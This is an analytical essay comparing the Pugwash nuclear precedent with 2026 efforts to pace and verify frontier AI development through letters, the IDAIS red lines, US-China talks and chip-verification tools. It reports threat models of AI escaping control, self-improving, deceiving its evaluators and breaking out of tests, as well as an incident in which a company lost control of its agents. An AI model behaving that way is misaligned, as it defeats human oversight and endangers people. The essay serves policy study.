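Whether the AI race is a true prisoner's dilemma affects what an agreement would need. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew that all its rivals had slowed down, because it could take the lead. An agreement would need penalties large enough to outweigh that advantage. But Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". If he and his competitors really would rather slow down together than win, their only problem is mistrust. Each would slow down once it could see that the others had, so reliable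 inspection would be almost enough.

The letter's request for technical tools fits a problem of mistrust better than a true prisoner's dilemma. Executives have good reasons to describe the problem as one of mistrust, so their statements don't prove that it is. Governments may also rank the outcomes differently from companies, and inspection alone would not keep a government to an agreement if it valued winning above a joint slowdown.

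### The paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026

The researchers' warnings became blunter in September. Pachocki urged "extreme caution" and wrote that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily for safety, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual, manageable progress, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. "Most people could die," he wrote, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

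On 28 September Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and eighteen others, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, set out the reasoning behind such warnings in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a sudden acceleration in which AI makes years of progress in AI within months or less. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, the Greek technology site InfoCom noted, just as Pugwash participants speak only for themselves. LeCun again took no part (HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*).

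The explosion would come from a feedback loop. AI systems that can do research as well as experts would add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a company that now employs thousands. Those systems would help design better and more efficient successors, and the same computers could then run more of them. But discoveries become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists measure the balance between these two effects with r, the returns to research effort.

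Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far makes AI software so much more efficient that the same computers can run 2^r times as many automated researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but 2^r times as many researchers are doing it, so

time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and if r is 1.9, 46 per cent less. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

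The condition that nothing else gets in the way is demanding. The authors list several possible obstacles, including limits on computing power for experiments, shortages of data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. Some of their best evidence that automation is under way comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its systems did 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Independent researchers have little access to the data behind such figures, which is one reason the authors want governments to demand them.

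The paper's main text mentions extinction only as the extreme case. If systems escaped human control, the result might include "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It gives as much attention to a danger between states. An intelligence explosion might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first.

Their requests went well beyond those of the July letter. They asked policymakers to consider the following:

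- compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and independent auditors working inside the companies
- safety requirements for continuing development, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and ways to halt particular experiments
- emergency plans, and safeguards against anyone, including a government, using AI to seize power

They also recognised that governments could abuse such controls, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

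The paper addressed policymakers everywhere, and its authors had it translated into Chinese. But it did not ask governments to set national interests aside. It advised states to share information about incidents, to clarify whether and how they would deter one another from speeding up automated research, and to simulate a crisis in war games. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the authors' own summary, gives the aim as agreements to pace progress "without fear of falling behind". The paper combines an appeal to common humanity with a national framing. Its authors think everyone is in danger and that no government will act on this unless it can protect its own position.

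### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closer than public letters to what Pugwash did in its early years, because they bring scientists from rival countries together for long enough to argue. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its aims included preventing human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that helped to organise the meeting.

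The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the English and Chinese text of a joint statement signed by nineteen people, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories believed that AI might "pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also called for red lines, defined dangers that would oblige a developer to immediately shut down a system and all its copies. They thought companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

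Unlike the Ditchley statement, the one from the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, mentions the Cold War. Its signatories recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear catastrophe and wrote that humanity needed such coordination again. They also spelled out the red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its designers about whether it would cross the other lines.

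In September 2024 participants at the third meeting, in Venice, discussed how to enforce the red lines, and former heads of state joined for the later part. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three proposals: emergency agreements between national safety authorities, proof of safety from developers before they release powerful models, and research on methods that would let states check one another's claims. In July 2025 participants in Shanghai, Hinton among them, again asked for proof of safety from developers and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

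The proposals changed over these two years from general principles towards verification, which governments would need before they could trust an agreement. It is much harder to tell whether the proposals influenced any government. Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. His claim is plausible, and he is well placed to know about China, but it is so far unproven because he named no law or regulation. He was also praising meetings that he had helped to convene, in an announcement by their organisers.

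The Dialogues also differ from early Pugwash in publishing a detailed statement with named signatories after each meeting. Scientists who sign proposals in public show colleagues on the other side that they can risk signing too. But a Chinese scientist is unlikely to sign anything that officials in Beijing strongly oppose, so the published agreements may leave out the hardest subjects.

### The Rome assembly, July 2026

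Pugwash took up AI mainly through its original subject, nuclear weapons. It was an organising partner of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War, held from 14 to 16 July 2026, with the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Nobel laureates met nuclear specialists, religious leaders, and AI industry representatives and workers. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary-general, told the assembly that humanity stood "at another historic crossroads". Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes panels on the use of AI in nuclear command systems, on autonomous weapons and on crises that escalate faster than people can think.

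On the last day, more than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration at the Capitol in Rome. The declaration, titled "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons", sets out six principles. The signatories saw "an equally dangerous AI race" beginning while the nuclear race worsened. They rejected the belief that fear or the threat of mutual destruction could bring lasting security, which puts them closer to the Kyoto scientists of 1962 than to most of Pugwash in the 1960s. The assembly urged leaders to halt both races and the public to mobilise, according to *AI for peace* by François Diaz-Maurin (2026) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rabinowitch's old magazine.

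The declaration is written on behalf of humanity, but its warning differs from that of the letters. Its signatories were concerned above all that AI would weaken human control over nuclear weapons, while Chan and colleagues worried that people would lose control of AI itself. A government could remove AI from its nuclear command system without slowing AI research, so the two warnings need different remedies, though both depend on rival governments trusting one another's promises.

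### Where the companies argue from national advantage

The companies that warn of a common danger also ask Washington to keep them ahead of China. In July 2026 the industry was arguing over open-weights models, which anyone can download and change. Anthropic published its position a few days before the pacing letter appeared. Willison quotes Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". Amodei also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a new model on the answers of someone else's model. He then signed the letter asking for an international effort to control the pace.

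The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks an American lead would give Washington time to be careful and something to bargain with. But a Chinese executive could say the same about a Chinese lead, and no agreement can give both countries the advantage. An argument for staying ahead therefore becomes an argument against an agreement unless somebody says how much of the lead his country would give up. Neither the letter nor the September paper includes a figure.

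Research institutes close to the government openly combine the same aims. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a strategy for the United States by RAND, the institute whose theory of muffled explosions had complicated the test-ban talks of 1959. Its purpose was to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". The strategy includes tools for verifying possible agreements, which would serve all of humanity, and an overhaul of American security agencies so that they can make full use of AI. RAND advises keeping every option open because nobody knows how the technology will develop. This is sensible advice for Washington, but planners in Beijing would see a rival preparing for victory as well as cooperation.

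### How governments have answered

In July 2025, before the call to prohibit superintelligence appeared, the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan presented AI as a competition for global dominance that the United States and its allies had to win, and proposed removing regulations that slowed American companies. The extinction warning of 2023 had not changed the government's view of AI as a contest.

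American officials began to hold back particular AI systems in 2026. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the Trump administration's unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper began with this disclosure. That summer Anthropic suspended two later models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another model after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Nolan reports that officials acted with few rules and little transparency.

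So the government already had the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and was willing to use it. But export controls are meant to keep valuable technology from foreigners, and they do not stop a company from using a model in its own research, where Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to begin. The administration treated dangerous models as a national security problem and did not limit the pace of research.

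Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development. President Trump answered publicly on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

On the same day, 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

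The government took up some of what the researchers had asked for. They had wanted independent auditors, and the accord includes auditors. They had spent three years warning about superintelligence, and the White House put the word in the accord's title. But the September paper had proposed that policymakers consider compulsory reports and limits on the growth of capabilities, and the accord contains neither. Trump had also ruled out a slowdown the same week. This looks like an early case of absorption, in which the government adopted the researchers' language and their mildest proposal but kept its strategy. The accord was about a week old on 7 October, so its auditors may yet have more influence than its wording suggests.

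On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Choosing an intelligence chief rather than a scientist or the head of a civilian regulator suggests that he sees superintelligence mainly as a question of national security.

The closest governments have come to answering in humanity's name was in talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On 25 September American officials announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Three days later, Chan and colleagues proposed sharing information about incidents, among other measures. No government has promised to slow down, but the United States and China, which would have to agree on any slowdown, now have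 a place to discuss it.

The United States and China do not agree on what to call their talks. According to the American account, both sides had accepted the term "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing had said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and the Chinese statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may mean little, since diplomats often allow each side its own wording, but it could affect the agenda. A dialogue on superintelligence would probably begin with systems that nobody can control, while one on AI could cover trade in computer chips, military uses or almost anything else that divides the two countries. The next exchange is due by November.

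## How far does the nuclear precedent apply to AI?

Several writers present the nuclear scientists as a model for AI researchers but draw different lessons from them. In the 2023 Project Syndicate article *AI's Pugwash Moment*, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, and Fadi Chehadé, who once ran the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, called for a new Pugwash movement. They wanted scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. They conceded that AI's destructive capacity was "still more theoretical than real", but thought that AI, like nuclear weapons, threatened humanity's existence. Their main evidence that such a movement could work was Pugwash's Nobel Prize, though the prize is stronger evidence that Pugwash was respected than that it had influence.

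A year later Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, put more weight on independence. He proposed a meeting of no more than two dozen AI scientists, free of commercial interests and geopolitical pressure. They would write the rules, companies would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would legislate only where necessary. Pugwash worked almost the opposite way, by seeking out people whose governments listened to them. Chehadé's scientists might write better rules than Pugwash did, but without that access they might have nobody to give them to.

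In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a successor to Pugwash. He sees the same split as in the Cold War, between the scientists who founded a field and fear its misuse and those scaling it up for power or profit. He thinks only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can correct the imbalance.

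Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, are more interested in the technical work. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they call on AI researchers to help invent ways of verifying agreements on military AI. They chose the nuclear precedent partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements under very high stakes. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws the broadest lesson, that rivals who contained nuclear threats can also contain those from AI (*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026).

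### Is the extinction warning too vague to act on?

A professor of AI objected to the 22-word statement the week it appeared, in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. The professor argued that the signatories had not described how AI could wipe out eight billion people, so they had given nobody anything to do. In the professor's view, the only clear way this could happen was through the use of AI to make weapons, and the Center for AI Safety's main example was chemical weapons, which are already illegal.

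This criticism of the 2023 statement was fair, but it applies less to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which describes a mechanism and proposes measures, although it says little about how a loss of control would lead to extinction. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto was more specific because it named fallout. Scientists later came to think that smoke from burning cities might be the greater danger to people far from the fighting. This did not weaken the manifesto's advice, because a warning can be wrong about the details and still justify the same precautions.

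A harder problem is that nobody knows how to calculate the risk from AI. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares this risk with the fear within the wartime bomb project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists understood the process well enough to calculate that this would almost certainly not happen. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory where James Franck worked, reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

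AI researchers have no agreed method of this kind. The estimates that AI Impacts collected in 2023 ranged from about 1 per cent, given by two self-described optimists, to near certainty. Even the optimists' figure is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit, so anyone who accepts his standard can object to the research without deciding which expert is right. But these figures are opinions, and someone could assign a 1 per cent risk to almost any new technology. A rule that stopped every such project would stop much harmless work.

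Biologists faced a similar problem in 1974, when a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The committee had no data on the danger, and many biologists disagreed with the request, but all of them complied. A conference at Asilomar, California, then allowed most of the work under strict rules, which the government adopted as a condition of funding. Berg later said that the scientists had overestimated the risk but had been right to be prudent.

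Asilomar is a better precedent than Pugwash for acting before there is proof of harm. However, the biologists were stopping their own experiments. The government could also enforce the rules because it paid for the research, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own money.

### Does AI harm its owner?

By 1955 Russell could point to Hiroshima, the *Lucky Dragon* and measurements of fallout. The best evidence about losing control of AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It proves that a company can lose control of its agents for several days, but not that it can lose control permanently. This makes the AI researchers' case harder to prove than the physicists' was.

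An event like Hiroshima may matter less for persuading governments. Hiroshima did not stop the arms race, and the physicists' first success, the 1963 test ban, came after years in which tests harmed people who were not at war. Repeated AI break-ins might have a similar effect, but governments could equally treat the problem as one of computer security.

Another difference helps the AI researchers' case. Governments with hydrogen bombs had a reason to keep them because they could use them to threaten others. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would not be tools, because they would pursue their own objectives. If so, no state could use one to threaten its rivals, and a government that cared only about its own country would have as much reason not to build one as a government that cared about everybody. Miotti appeals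 to national interest in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that such systems would undermine "the sovereignty of every nation, America included".

The argument would fail with a government that expected to keep control. Systems just short of superintelligence would be extremely useful to armies and companies, and nobody knows how close a developer can safely go. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Only someone who thinks the winner would control the AI could believe this.

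### Who the scientists are, and who owns the technology

Unlike the 1955 signatories, many of the AI researchers who warn of extinction could slow AI development by refusing to work on it. But their warnings may also serve their employers. Bengio and other academics are closer to Gardels's disinterested scientists, though they see less of what happens inside the companies.

Private ownership also limits what governments can promise one another. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications about missiles and treaties at any hour. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that this works because each government reports its own actions. The US government, however, learned of some of this year's AI break-ins only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that an incident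 channel with China would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

But the world's leading AI companies are few, and most are in the United States and China. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, according to an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Neither country's law gives independent evaluators a permanent place inside a company while it trains a model. To do so, the United States would have to create a new power and China would have to extend its existing one. Private ownership therefore makes an agreement harder to start but need not prevent one.

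### Access to leaders and freedom to speak

When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists rarely met. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers now collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Their governments also talk directly, and Trump and Xi met three times between spring and November 2026. A group convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Its work "helps inform official discussions", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, though neither government has endorsed its proposals.

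The two sides can now meet without the help of unofficial talks, which makes an agreement on AI easier to reach but leaves a new Pugwash with less to do. The black boxes mattered in 1962 because scientists offered diplomats an idea that the diplomats had not managed to agree on themselves. Unofficial talks on AI could still provide ideas of that kind.

Chinese scientists work under a government that watches what they say, as Chinese delegates to Pugwash did in 1960. But unlike a Soviet physicist who criticised missile defences in 1964, they can now discuss loss of control over AI without departing from the official position. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance with no legal force, names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments.

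It is harder to know whether the two sides mean the same thing. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI's dangers partly as threats to the Communist Party's security, so it might consider a system that criticised the Party to be out of control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, writing for the Brookings and Tsinghua group, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different things. His proposal is encouraging because it came from the Chinese side and would bind his own government too.

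American participants face a different kind of pressure. Al-Sayed writes that the Trump administration has attacked what it calls "doomerism" among AI developers and cited the need to outpace China. A company scientist who disagrees risks losing a contract or a job, but does not risk prison.

### Can talks keep up?

In the eight years between the Udaipur conference and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, interceptors improved but the argument about them stayed the same. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's software development abilities double every seven months. At that rate, they would double nearly fourteen times in eight years, and an AI agreement that took as long to reach would cover obsolete systems.

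Better methods also undermine any limit on computing power. If governments capped the number of chips allowed for one training run, and better methods doubled what those chips could achieve each year, a developer could do eight times as much after three years without breaking the limit. Negotiators would therefore need to give somebody the power to lower the limit as methods improved. Limits on missiles did not weaken in this way.

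But some Cold War measures moved quickly. Khrushchev took up the black-box proposal within months, and American seismologists were at work in Kazakhstan within weeks of signing their agreement. Leaders can get a technical measure quickly once they want it. Most of the time was spent reaching that point, and AI researchers have less time to reach it.

### What could inspectors measure?

The precedent is weakest on verification. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other countries, but training a dangerous AI model looks much like training a safe one, even to somebody standing in the data centre. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can distinguish dangerous AI models from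 safe ones in this way, because methods of reading a model's internal workings do not yet give results that all experts accept.

The hardware is easier to check, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspection of data centres as possible now, but inspectors are expensive and cannot watch all the time. The most thorough audits, which would include taking chips apart to look for tampering, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

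A cheaper measure would use the speed of light to locate chips. A trusted server sends a chip a question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

d ≤ ct / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, c the speed of light and t the time between question and reply. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A cheat can delay an answer but cannot speed one up. The check assumes that nobody has copied the secret code by which the chip identifies itself, and it shows where a chip is but nothing about what it is doing.

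*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to the sealed seismic station. The device would sit on the cables of a data centre and record fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from all the data that went in and out. If the owner later claimed that the machines had been doing harmless work, an inspector could check the claim against the fingerprints. The device is meant to let both sides trust the record without trusting each other's chips.

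Both sides would have reason to accept such a device, because Washington would get evidence that did not depend on Chinese officials and Beijing would not have to let foreign staff live on the site or inspect its models. But a seismic station recorded only ground movements, while this device would handle a company's most valuable secrets, and a single flaw could expose them. It would also miss any undeclared data centre. The 50 hidden warheads posed the same problem, though a data centre large enough to matter would be harder to hide than a bomb.

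| Measure | What it could show | How developed it is |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That an accident was not an attack | Agreed in principle in September 2026 |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are on a declared site | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
| Timing checks | Roughly where a chip is | Possible with existing technology, but not yet in use for export controls |
| Sealed network device | Whether declared work matches the record | Design on paper |
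| Test of a finished model | Whether it would escape control | No method that experts generally accept |

The measures closest to being ready for use do the least to address loss of control. A slowdown would need several of the other measures at once. In July 2026 a group of researchers proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Inspectors would have to count chips, check what they were being used for and be confident that there were no others.

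Chinese and western authors have begun some of this work together. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study of what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie. The study resembles the 1962 Pugwash statement on black boxes, but the 1962 signatories had a machine that seismologists already knew how to build.

Pugwash doubts that governments should wait for such machines. Its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a report on a meeting it held with 20 specialists on 13 July 2026, states that arms control models "cannot be transferred directly to AI", because AI has many uses and private companies develop much of it. It recommends agreeing early on basic rules, even if nobody can yet verify them. The most important is that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The report also recommends regulating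 the military use of AI rather than all AI development. That approach would miss the danger that most worries Chan and colleagues, which could arise in a company's own research without a weapon involved.

### What would a version that suits governments look like?

The first example came in November 2026, when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that American companies had to keep their lead, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. In the Chinese account of the meeting,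 Xi called more broadly for AI to remain always under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

The agreement could still reduce the risk of war. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which five language models, playing national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Rome workshop also warned that a person who approves a machine's recommendation under pressure may have only nominal control. The agreement does nothing about a company losing control of a system in its own laboratory. Like the test ban, it does not restrict development, but the test ban prohibited tests that other countries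 could detect.

Fujimoto and Benz describe an AI version of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat might persuade both sides to slow down. But American physicists in the 1960s wanted a nuclear balance in which neither side would gain by striking first, and they would have disliked a scheme that works only if somebody strikes before the project succeeds. The attacker would have to judge from outside how close the project was to success, and a mistake could start a war.

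Fist and colleagues offer a milder plan. They want the United States to speed up research on verification and extend its lead over China, which would give it more time to manage the risks and a stronger bargaining position. Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones but only one month apart from each other. A company that stopped alone would lose its place within weeks, so the government would have to make them all stop together. The country could then spend up to nine months on safety without falling behind China. If the companies spent that time building stronger systems instead, the lead would not make anyone safer, and it would give China a reason to hurry. The plan proposes thresholds at which companies would move people away from the riskiest research, but Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing down would be worthwhile.

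A tool built for national advantage could also serve a later agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends timing checks and inspections to enforce American export controls, and suggests that governments could test these methods on exports before using them in an international agreement. The engineering would be much the same, but it would matter a great deal who received the results. An international commission was to have checked the black boxes, and neither side could have used them to deny the other anything. If only the Commerce Department received the location data, Chinese officials would see the checks as part of an embargo and have strong reason to circumvent them. They might accept the same checks if they could also see where the United States kept its own chips.
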